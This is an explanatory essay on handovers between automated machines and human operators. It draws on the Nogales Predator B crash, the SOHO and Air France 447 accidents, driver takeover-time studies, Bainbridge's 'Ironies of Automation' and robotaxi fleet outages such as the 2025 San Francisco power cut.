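On 25 April 2006, a Predator B owned by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was patrolling the Mexican border at night. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station at an army airfield. NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes two nearly identical consoles in the station, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who operated the camera.

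Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was controlling. On the console flying the aircraft, the forward position let fuel reach the engine and the middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position locked it. The camera operator's lever was normally in the middle, so if that console took over the aircraft with the lever still there, the engine would stop.

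Shortly after the pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 am, a screen on his console went blank and came back with frozen data. He decided to move to the camera console, and the agent got up and left the station. The pilot checked that the ignition was "hot" and that the stability system was on, which are the first two items on the checklist for changing consoles. The other three items are to match the levers to those on the old console. He said he was in a "hurry", and he did not use the checklist or match the levers.

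The pilot transferred control at 3:32:57 am. Four seconds later an engine-out warning appeared. He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, the main screen in front of him was set up for camera operators, who don't use engine data, so it showed none. The warning was one of several on a crowded lower display, and every fault triggered the same tone. A technician in the station heard the tone and thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link.

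The pilot wrongly told the technician that the second console had frozen too. The NTSB believes he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognized the failure quickly. Instead, the crew switched off the ground station's radio link to trigger the aircraft's "lost-link" procedure, which was supposed to make it climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course by itself. Without an engine, it could not climb. The aircraft had already shut down its satellite link to save battery power, so switching off the radio removed the only remaining way to reopen the fuel valve. The aircraft glided into a hillside within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt.

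### The check that each step lacked

The table pairs each step with a check that could have interrupted the sequence. The last check is inferred from the accident, and the others come from CBP's rules or the NTSB's findings.

| Step | What went wrong | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | After two lockups, a technician swapped circuit cards between the consoles and the flight went ahead | Finding the cause first; the station's log listed 16 lockups in under five months |
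| Staffing | The pilot's instructor was in a hangar nearby | CBP's condition that this pilot fly only with an instructor in the station |
| Changing seats | Nobody took the second seat | The checklist's rule that pilots occupy both seats, ready to switch back |
| Setting the levers | The fuel lever stayed in the middle | The checklist's instruction to match the levers |
| Transferring control | The system accepted the mismatch | A lock that blocks the transfer while the levers disagree |
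| Reading the warning | The crew did not recognize an engine failure | A distinct alarm for a stopped engine |
| Starting the lost-link procedure | The procedure needed engine power | Confirming that the engine was running before cutting the link |

The pilot had phoned his instructor, who reached the station shortly after the technician switched off the link. The instructor looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. If he had checked them a few minutes earlier, he might have saved the aircraft.

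The pilot was badly prepared for this switch. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B, compared with 519 on the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever to match. He had not completed the training modules on handovers, and the NTSB found no record of specific training in switching consoles.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. That understates the role of the console. Two crews made much the same mistake within two years, so its design is at least as much to blame as the people. In July 2004, switching between operating positions had cut off the fuel and shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard, although that crew managed to restart it.

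After the crash, CBP and General Atomics proposed blocking transfers while the levers did not match, but they had not given investigators enough detail to judge the proposal. *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (NTSB, 2007) also recommended that a backup pilot, or someone who provides equal safety, be readily available. Blocking transfers would be the stronger protection because it works even when the crew is hurrying.

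The pilot very likely had time to read a five-item checklist, as the aircraft's condition probably did not require the crew to hurry. The engine ran until the transfer, and the NTSB notes that the autopilot was holding altitude, speed and heading before the link was lost. The technician said he told the pilot twice that they needed to switch consoles.

### How long drivers need to take over

A driver who has to take over a moving car has limited time to do it. A person who has neither controlled nor followed a system for some time is *out of the loop* when they suddenly have to act on it. Researchers usually measure *takeover time*, the time from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

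In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The drivers believed the system was flawless and were busy with a task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved to reveal a crash in their lane, and the system told them to take over. Half had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven. The researchers excluded four of these drivers, who had noticed the crash early. Another group drove the same route without automation.

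| Measure | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s | – | – |
| First deliberate steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s | – | – |
| Acceleration during the manoeuvre, in m/s² | 6.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Drivers with the shorter warning reacted sooner but did worse. Three of them made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both automated groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty in the simulation, but on a real road some of those who didn't look might have hit a car in their blind spot.

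Even with two extra seconds, drivers taking over from automation had accelerations about three times as high as those of manual drivers. The difference between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. The manual groups were very small, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

Drivers also take longer to resume control when they have more time to do it. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong, while they were reading a newspaper or monitoring the system at 70 mph. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton want designers to allow for the whole range, because an average doesn't show how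 long the slowest drivers take.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the widest comparison, covering 520 average or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all from simulators. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, according to a later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

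Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more where the average was longer. Adding a fixed margin to the average would therefore give the slowest drivers too little time in the conditions that slow everyone down. The researchers call for more work on the difference between a driver's ability to take over and the motivation to do so. For example, the driver who took 25.7 seconds might have taken over in five if a wreck had appeared ahead.

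Practice made drivers faster too, which affects how well experiments represent ordinary use. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which each participant went through nine takeovers, each requested 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A car owner might go months without a request and then receive one after an hour of inattention.

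### Touching the controls is not yet driving well

In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath measured the physical takeover separately from signs that the driver understood the traffic. Sixty people aged 20 to 76 drove on a simulated motorway. Some drove manually, some monitored the automation, and others read articles or played Tetris on a tablet. The table shows when 90% of highly distracted drivers had taken each step.

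| Step after the request | Time |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 s |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Glanced at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

A manufacturer that measured only how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel would allow about half the time these drivers needed to check their surroundings. At 120 km/h, a car travels 400 to 500 metres in 12 to 15 seconds. A glance at a mirror doesn't prove that drivers understood what they saw. Even drivers who had been monitoring the road reacted later than those driving manually.

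These figures come from a simulator. Kuehn and colleagues cite research in which simulator times correlate well with those in real cars, but *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that the two can differ substantially. Both can be true, because a simulator may rank situations correctly and still give times that are too short or too long.

Recent studies agree that how quickly a person takes over is a poor measure of safety, but they disagree about what to measure instead. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) concludes that mental load and spare mental capacity matter more for the quality of a takeover than situation awareness alone. It cites an experiment by Agrawal and Peeta in which drivers' situation awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk, while mental stress made their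 driving worse. More information could therefore do harm if it overloads the person taking over. But these drivers were in the car, and the result may not apply to a remote operator who starts with no knowledge of the scene.

Gold and colleagues found that drivers who reacted faster drove less well, which is a good reason not to use reaction time as a measure of takeover quality. One of the two experiments in *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) nevertheless uses it.

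Many real takeovers happen without a request from the system, so response time can't be measured from one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines partially automated cars on real roads, whose drivers must supervise and often intervene unprompted. It therefore times the driver's first action relative to when the automation switched off. The police officer who moved the Waymo on Nueces Street in Austin also acted without a request from the car, so he could choose when to begin.

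### What a standstill changes

A person taking over a stationary car can look around for 15 seconds without travelling half a kilometre. Even in the earlier hypothetical example, where the car is in a live lane, taking those 15 seconds is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an error by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

Stopping a vehicle does not align its controls with the operator's. Suppose a car has stopped with its front wheels turned left, and a remote operator takes over with the steering wheel centred. Either the wheels swing straight at the transfer, or the car sets off to the left when the operator expects it to go straight. A foot already resting on the accelerator can also move the car as soon as the command gets through. As with the Predator's lever, each control may be in a normal position before the transfer but have a new effect after it.

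It can also be unclear who is in control at a standstill, and the experiments had different rules for this. In the simulator that Gold and colleagues used, the automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked. This suits an emergency because the driver needn't look for a switch, but someone could take control accidentally by knocking the wheel. To identify deliberate actions, the researchers ignored steering of less than two degrees and very light braking. In the experiment by Kuehn and colleagues, the automation stayed on until the driver pulled a lever or pressed the brake, so a driver could be holding the wheel while the car was still driving itself.

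A stationary vehicle can avoid both problems by requiring a deliberate act to transfer control and staying still until it has confirmed the change. At Nogales, the pilot could not tell whether his new console was controlling the aircraft. It was also unclear who was responsible for the decision to cut the link. The pilot said that he made it, while the technician said that he told the pilot they had to do it. Neither the pilot nor air traffic control declared an emergency, although the NTSB says one of them should have.

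When more people are involved, it is easier for them to be unsure who is doing what. When Tesla had a safety monitor in the car and a remote driver at the controls, each could have assumed the other was watching the path. Shi and colleagues describe another category of command, "remote intervention", in which a distant person overrides the automated system without driving, for example by releasing the car to start or switching it off. A field worker leaning into a stopped car needs to know that nobody can release it remotely, so the person on the spot should be able to block every remote command until they clear the block themselves.

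### Returning control to the machine

In event-based remote driving, as Shi and colleagues define it, a remote driver drives for a limited time or distance and then hands the task back to the automated system. In Brettin and colleagues' construction-site example, this happens in a single step, when the connection closes and the car continues by itself. In practice, the automated system may not have registered much of what happened while the remote driver was in control.

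Driving software tracks other road users over time, which helps it predict where they will go. If it kept tracking them while a person drove, it may be ready to resume at once. If the operator rebooted it, as Tesla's staff can, it has to find its own position again and has no history for anything around it. An old instruction can also remain active after the person has driven, such as permission to cross a line that is now 50 metres behind the car. If the obstacle that stopped the car is still ahead, the car may stop again, perhaps in a worse place.

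The second handover at Nogales was a return of this kind. When the crew cut the link, they gave the aircraft back to its automation in a condition the lost-link procedure did not allow for. Another pilot had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet during set-up, and the NTSB found that the pilots did not know the actual flight path at the start of the procedure.

Eriksson and Stanton also timed drivers as they switched from manual back to automated driving. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) calls their study likely the first in-depth look at this switch. But the time a driver takes to hand back control does not show whether the automated system is ready to drive.

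### A sequence for handing over

These failures suggest a handover in six steps.

| Step | Failure it guards against | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still until the handover is complete | Too little time | Simulator drivers did better with longer warnings, but in moving cars |
| Show the machine's state and its reason for stopping | Acting without understanding | In field trials, operators understood a vehicle much sooner when it reported that its plan had failed |
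| Match the controls to the machine | Unexpected movement or shutdown | Two engine shutdowns after switches; the NTSB could not assess the proposed lock |
| Accept control explicitly | Doubt about who is in charge | Gold and Kuehn used different rules in separate experiments, so their results do not compare them |
| Act within limits | A slip that becomes a crash | Two experiments found fewer collisions with shared control than with direct control |
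| Confirm the return | Resuming with an outdated picture | Eriksson and Stanton timed the drivers, not the machine's readiness |

None of these experiments tests all six steps together. A person can also take over supervision instead of full manual control. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, with 32 people plus 16 for comparison. The car kept driving when it reached its limits, while the person supervised. This leaves fewer controls to match, but the person has to notice when supervision is no longer enough.

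The system should match the operator's controls to the vehicle's wherever it can. It can refuse the transfer until the operator's wheel and pedals match the vehicle's, or it can turn a motorized wheel to the right angle. The operator should accept control explicitly by pressing a control used for nothing else. The system should then give the vehicle, the operator's screen and anyone at the roadside the same name for who is in control. To return control, the software shows what it detects and its planned path while the car is stationary, and the operator checks both against the scene before releasing the car. If they don't match the scene, the operator keeps control and the car stays where it is.

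When a robotaxi is blocking an ambulance, an officer taking control has no time to read a long explanation, so the handover sequence has to allow for shortcuts. The explanation is the best step to shorten, because someone at the scene can see most of what matters. The sequence should still include matching the controls and confirming who is in charge, since the vehicle can check both in a fraction of a second.

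## Acting on the wrong explanation of the stop

A person can take control correctly and still choose the wrong action, because the right one depends on why the machine stopped. Suppose a car has stopped because it detects an object in its lane. If the object is real, the car should wait or go around it. If dirt on a sensor is causing a false detection, the car can move on, but only slowly, because the dirt may also be hiding real objects.

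The person taking over usually has to infer why the machine stopped from its own readings, some of which may come from the broken part. A second instrument helps only if the person can tell which one is wrong when the two disagree.

### How controllers lost a spacecraft that was safe

The US and European space agencies launched the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) in 1995 to study the Sun. On the evening of 24 June 1998, the spacecraft entered its protective mode, in which it stays pointed at the Sun and waits for instructions. Its controllers lost contact with it less than six hours later. The agencies' joint investigation board found nothing wrong with the spacecraft and attributed the loss to errors on the ground (NASA/ESA, 1998).

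Three gyroscopes measured how fast SOHO was rolling around the axis that points at the Sun. Gyro A guided the thrusters in the protective mode, Gyro B triggered an alarm if the roll was too fast, and Gyro C served the main computer. Gyros wear out, so the operations team had rewritten some stored command sequences to use them less. One sequence stopped Gyro A but omitted the command that let the spacecraft restart it in an emergency. Another left Gyro B on a setting that made its reading 20 times the true roll rate. At 7:16 pm US Eastern time, that reading triggered the protective mode, although SOHO was behaving normally.

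The controllers found and corrected the error in Gyro B's setting but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped. A stopped gyro reads zero, just as a working one does when the spacecraft isn't rolling. As the controllers began to restore normal operation, the computer took its roll readings from Gyro A and applied the small correction that a running gyro needs. Because Gyro A had stopped, the correction looked like a roll, which added up to about 0.15 degrees in 15 minutes at the value the controllers had entered. The computer fired the thrusters to cancel this false roll. SOHO then began to roll, but Gyro A still read zero. Within a minute, Gyro B's alarm put the spacecraft back into its protective mode.

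The two gyros now gave different readings. An engineer from the manufacturer and the team's mission manager decided that Gyro B was faulty, and the controllers switched it off at 11:53 pm. But Gyro B was measuring the roll correctly. When the controllers repeated the recovery, the thrusters spun SOHO up again, and no roll alarm stopped them. The protective mode came on for a third time once the spacecraft had tilted more than five degrees away from the Sun, but without a true roll reading it could not steady the craft. The controllers lost contact just before 12:44 am.

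According to the board, they blamed Gyro B because its reading differed from Gyro A's, but this difference was equally good evidence against Gyro A. Gyro B had caused a false alarm a few hours earlier, which may have made them more likely to suspect it.

### The checks that haste removed

SOHO's designers had built the protective mode to last at least 48 hours, so that engineers could understand a problem before taking any risk. The controllers began the first recovery about two hours after the alarm and the second after only 46 minutes. The NASA/ESA board concluded that they had not taken enough time to assess the spacecraft. It also criticized the schedule, which packed demanding work into six days with no spare time and no extra staff for the core team. The team was hurrying to return SOHO to its observations, and the manufacturer's engineer was also dealing with conflicting simulator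 results and a request from a scientist when the second alarm came.

The controllers did not confirm that Gyro A was spinning or examine the last three sets of readings stored before the alarm, although their own script required both. They had moved from a new control room that could display those readings conveniently back to the old one, which could not. Gyro A's reading also stayed at zero while the thrusters were firing, which should have made them suspicious. The rules required a formal review before anyone declared a key component broken, but nobody convened one. The board found that checking Gyro A at any time in those five hours would have prevented the loss.

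The controllers could also have chosen well without knowing which gyro was wrong. The table, inferred from the board's account, compares their options after the second alarm.

| Action | If Gyro B was faulty | If Gyro A had stopped, as it had |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off Gyro B and resume | Recovery goes ahead without a roll alarm | SOHO spins up with nothing to stop it early |
| Leave Gyro B on and resume | Another false alarm | Gyro B's alarm interrupts the spin again |
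| Stay in the protective mode and check Gyro A | Some lost observing time | The controllers find the fault |

Waiting and checking had the smallest downside, whichever explanation was correct. This carried some risk, because SOHO was already rolling and its protective mode depended on the stopped gyro. But the spacecraft was still facing the Sun and had enough power, and the check needed only data it had already recorded.

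SOHO survived, and ESA's *Recovery of SOHO spacecraft continues successfully as Investigation Board releases final report* (1998) reports that recovery work was going well by the end of August. When a car runs someone over after a wrong diagnosis, there is no similar chance to reverse the harm.

### Air France 447

An aircraft in flight can't stop while its crew works out what is wrong. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night, while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots had to fly by hand. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. This account comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil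 aviation accident investigators.

The aircraft crashed because of an *aerodynamic stall*, which is unrelated to a machine stopping to wait for help. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and it loses much of its lift. This can happen with the engines at full power, as it did here. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

After the autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed, and in less than a minute was outside the range in which it could keep flying. The original fault did not require a climb. The flight controls still tended to hold the aircraft level, so according to BEA the pilot needed to make moderate inputs, mainly to keep the wings level. The false speed readings caused by ice lasted about a minute at most.

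Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. His statement was correct but incomplete, and neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The messages on their screens listed consequences of the fault, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and gave a maximum speed, but none identified the fault itself.

That limit may have made it seem that the aircraft was flying too fast. A pilot might respond to excessive speed by raising the nose and reducing thrust, but raising the nose makes an aerodynamic stall worse. BEA considers it possible that the pilot at the controls believed he was too fast, because he reduced thrust twice and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. In between, he applied maximum thrust, which suggests that he was also responding to the stall warning. His beliefs can only be inferred from the recordings of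 what he did and said.

The stall warning became misleading. It sounded for 54 seconds and then stopped as the stall deepened, because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning resumed. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped again. Lowering the nose would have looked like a mistake to someone who expected a correct input to silence the alarm.

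The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Like a remote operator connecting to a stalled car, he had missed the events that explained what he saw. BEA says he would have needed to ask the copilots what had happened, but the situation was too urgent.

Other crews had also failed to apply the airspeed procedure in earlier incidents, and nearly all those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. Their aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths. Crews can therefore survive without a diagnosis if they make only small inputs, but a large input can create a new emergency before anyone has understood the first.

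### Qantas 72

Pilots can also recover an aircraft from an automation fault without knowing its cause. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, another A330, was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began producing false readings. These led the flight computers to register a dangerously high angle of attack and push the nose down twice in less than three minutes. More than 100 people were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts. The captain pulled the nose back up, and the crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

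The captain could see in daylight that the nose had dropped, and raising it was right whatever the cause. The false commands were brief, so the aircraft soon responded to him again. The crew could compare the faulty displays with those supplied by the healthy units, and they chose to land instead of continuing to Perth with a fault they did not understand. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigated the event, never established what had triggered the fault in the unit.

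The Air France crew had a harder task because it was dark and all their speed displays became unreliable, so the comparison doesn't show that the Qantas pilots were better. Their success depended on a simple corrective action, reliable instruments to check the result, and automation that stopped opposing their inputs. A remote operator who switches off a car's collision avoidance because it seems faulty may have none of these advantages.

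### Bainbridge's argument

The two Air France copilots had about 2,900 and 6,500 flying hours, but neither had trained in manual flying at high altitude. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains why highly automated systems tend to produce such gaps. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong.

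1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator inherits an arbitrary collection of jobs, often with little support.
2. A takeover usually happens when something is wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.
3. Manual skill deteriorates without use. An expert who has only been monitoring may overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the machine's response reflects a fault or the expert's own poor control.
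4. The knowledge needed for diagnosis fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results.
5. Operators need time to build up a picture of what the process is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it.
6. Watching the automation doesn't solve the problem, because even a motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

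She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

The pilot at the controls of Flight 447 overcorrected, moving his stick almost from one end of its range to the other to level the wings. The BEA attributes the resulting oscillations partly to his surprise and partly to the time he needed to adapt to an unfamiliar control mode. He had gained little practice at this task in his flying hours because the autopilot normally did it.

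The argument that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks is weaker when a person can easily handle what stopped the machine, as when a car stops for a plastic bag that anybody would recognize. But the remaining tasks may become harder as automation improves. Static obstacles now make up a much smaller share of Motional's remote interactions than they did in 2022. If the software has learned to handle simple obstructions, the remaining requests probably contain a larger share of confusing scenes.

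Bainbridge also recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A driverless car attempts this when it stops at the kerb. The stop gives an operator time to build a picture of the situation, but doesn't restore the knowledge needed to interpret it.

### What the experiments tested

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system that suggested or made decisions. They varied how much control people kept, then made the system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

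This supports Bainbridge's claim that people who have not been in control lack an up-to-date understanding of the situation. It does not test her claim that skill decays, which would require following operators over months. The measured harm was slow decisions, which matter much less for a car stopped at a quiet kerb than for an aircraft in flight. The greater danger for a stopped car is a quick decision based on a wrong explanation of why it stopped.

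Endsley and Kaber tested a wider range of automation levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people carried out a simulated control task, with different parts automated in different trials, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the execution of decisions helped most while the automation worked, but people recovered less well from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved situation awareness, so taking work away from people doesn't always make them less aware.

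*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance when the automation failed. These declines were most likely when automation went beyond helping people interpret information and began to select actions for them. Endsley and Kaber, however, found a benefit when they automated choices, so the effect of automating a particular step seems to depend on the task.

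The meta-analysis is the stronger evidence for the general trade-off because it doesn't depend on one simulated task. But laboratory experiments seldom last long enough for an expert to lose a skill, and they can't show how well a remote specialist will understand an unusual stall after a year on the job.

Slides by SA Technologies, a company that Endsley founded, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding the state it is in. When a stalled car requests help, the operator doesn't have to detect the problem but still has to understand the car's state. SOHO's controllers also knew at once that something had happened, but they misunderstood the spacecraft's state for more than five hours.

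### Whether full-time specialists keep the skill

Remote operation companies can fairly reply that Bainbridge's argument concerns people who rarely have to intervene, whereas a remote agent may deal with stalls all day. She notes herself that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling the process and thinking about it. Vay's remote drivers also made far fewer errors as they gained experience. For common problems, a full-time remote agent is likely to do better than an engineer or a police officer who steps in once a year.

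The reply is weaker for rare problems. To use invented numbers, suppose one request in 10,000 involves a hidden danger, such as a person under the car, and an agent handles 100 requests per shift. The agent would meet such a case once in 100 shifts, or about twice a year. In all other cases the ordinary explanation would be correct, so the agent would get very good at handling ordinary stalls and have more and more reason to expect one.

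Operators can also draw the wrong lesson from experience if nobody examines the near misses. In March 1998, SOHO's controllers had taken a similar shortcut while recovering from the protective mode, which triggered the mode again. They recovered the spacecraft without lasting damage, but NASA/ESA found that the episode had given the team a "false sense of confidence" in its ability to recover. A remote agent can gain the same false confidence from wrong answers that do no harm. For example, if an agent misreads a school bus's signals and no child steps out, the car drives on and the request closes like any other.

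Companies need to tell agents about their mistakes, including those that caused no harm. They can find these mistakes by reviewing a sample of closed requests against the vehicle's later recordings, which often show what the object or signal really was. The sample should include requests that agents resolved quickly, since a fast answer may mean that the case was easy or that nobody checked an assumption.

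People have to practise rare cases in simulation, and the value of that practice depends on whether it surprises them. Air France's pilots had practised losing their airspeed readings, but they knew the scenario, and the exercise included none of the many messages that appeared on Flight 447. Bainbridge points out that trainers can't simulate faults they don't know about, so they should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. A remote agent could practise with recorded stalls in which the obvious cause is sometimes wrong. The agent would have to name a second possible cause and find a reading that distinguishes the two before releasing the car. If no reading does, the agent should choose an action that is safe under both explanations, which on a quiet street usually means leaving the car where it is.

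## One operator, many stalled machines

Checking a second explanation before releasing a car takes time, and other cars may be waiting for the same agent. This usually matters little, because cars get stuck in different places for different reasons. But a fleet's cars share streets, software and a control centre, so a single event can stop many of them at once while the number of agents on duty stays the same.

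### Stalls with a shared cause

Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event disables several units at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and blocked the travel lanes. Tandon and colleagues list the case among their eleven entries.

A larger failure occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, though officials reported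 no injuries. One passenger needed 30 minutes to reach a customer representative, according to ForkLog (2026).

Crowds and weather can have the same effect. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, traffic and road closures trapped about a dozen Waymos, some for so long that their batteries ran out. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that tow trucks had to remove some of them. That November, Waymo paused service in the city after several cars blocked flooded intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

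Remote advice would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. If a company's central system fails, its agents may be unable to reach the cars. On 4 July the cars had nowhere to go, so no advice could have freed them. An agent can help most when a car can drive on and only needs someone to confirm what it has detected, as was the case for many Waymos during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

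### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car also asked a remote agent to confirm that it should proceed, and waited at the intersection until an agent responded. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

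Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the company says its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests to its agents rose far above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars remained at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots.

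Waymo attributes the surge to the scale and length of the outage. Darkness may also have contributed, though Waymo does not mention it. The sun set just before 5 pm that day, and an unlit signal is harder to recognize in the dark.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car needing outside help to proceed. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest required someone to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed an agent's help. Its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to have counted stops rather than vehicles when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

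*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of these incidents, immobile Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. The agency considers these numbers too low because its staff were too busy keeping services running to report every incident.

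Three incidents affected the fire department:

- At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo in the way and had to move it before more crews could get through. This was well before the surge that Waymo describes.
- An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a crew on its way to a fire in Chinatown. At 5:53 pm a dispatcher was still on hold with the company, 21 minutes after the city had first told it to keep its cars out of the area.

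A car blocking a street can prompt both a help request from its own software and a call from the emergency services, so the surge overloaded Waymo's emergency hotline as well as its remote agents. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that the mayor sent Waymo's chief executive five texts in three hours, naming places where robotaxis were blocking traffic.

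Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That is mostly right, although the software determined when the cars requested help and how long they waited. Waymo had a warning six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response, according to SFMTA, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

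### How many vehicles one agent can handle

Roboticists use a measure called *fan-out* to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed it in the early 2000s for people controlling several robots. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it going again:

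fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can handle ten of them. This calculation assumes that the robots take turns, each needing help just as the person finishes with the previous one. Requests that arrive at random sometimes overlap, so the practical limit is lower even on a quiet day. A power cut lowers it further for self-driving cars, because each car needs help more often and many need it at the same time.

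Waymo's letter to Senator Markey confirms the often-quoted figure of about 70 agents, which is the number on duty worldwide at any one time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. Roughly half of these agents are in the Philippines. The letter dates from February 2026, so the number on duty on the evening of the power cut may have been different.

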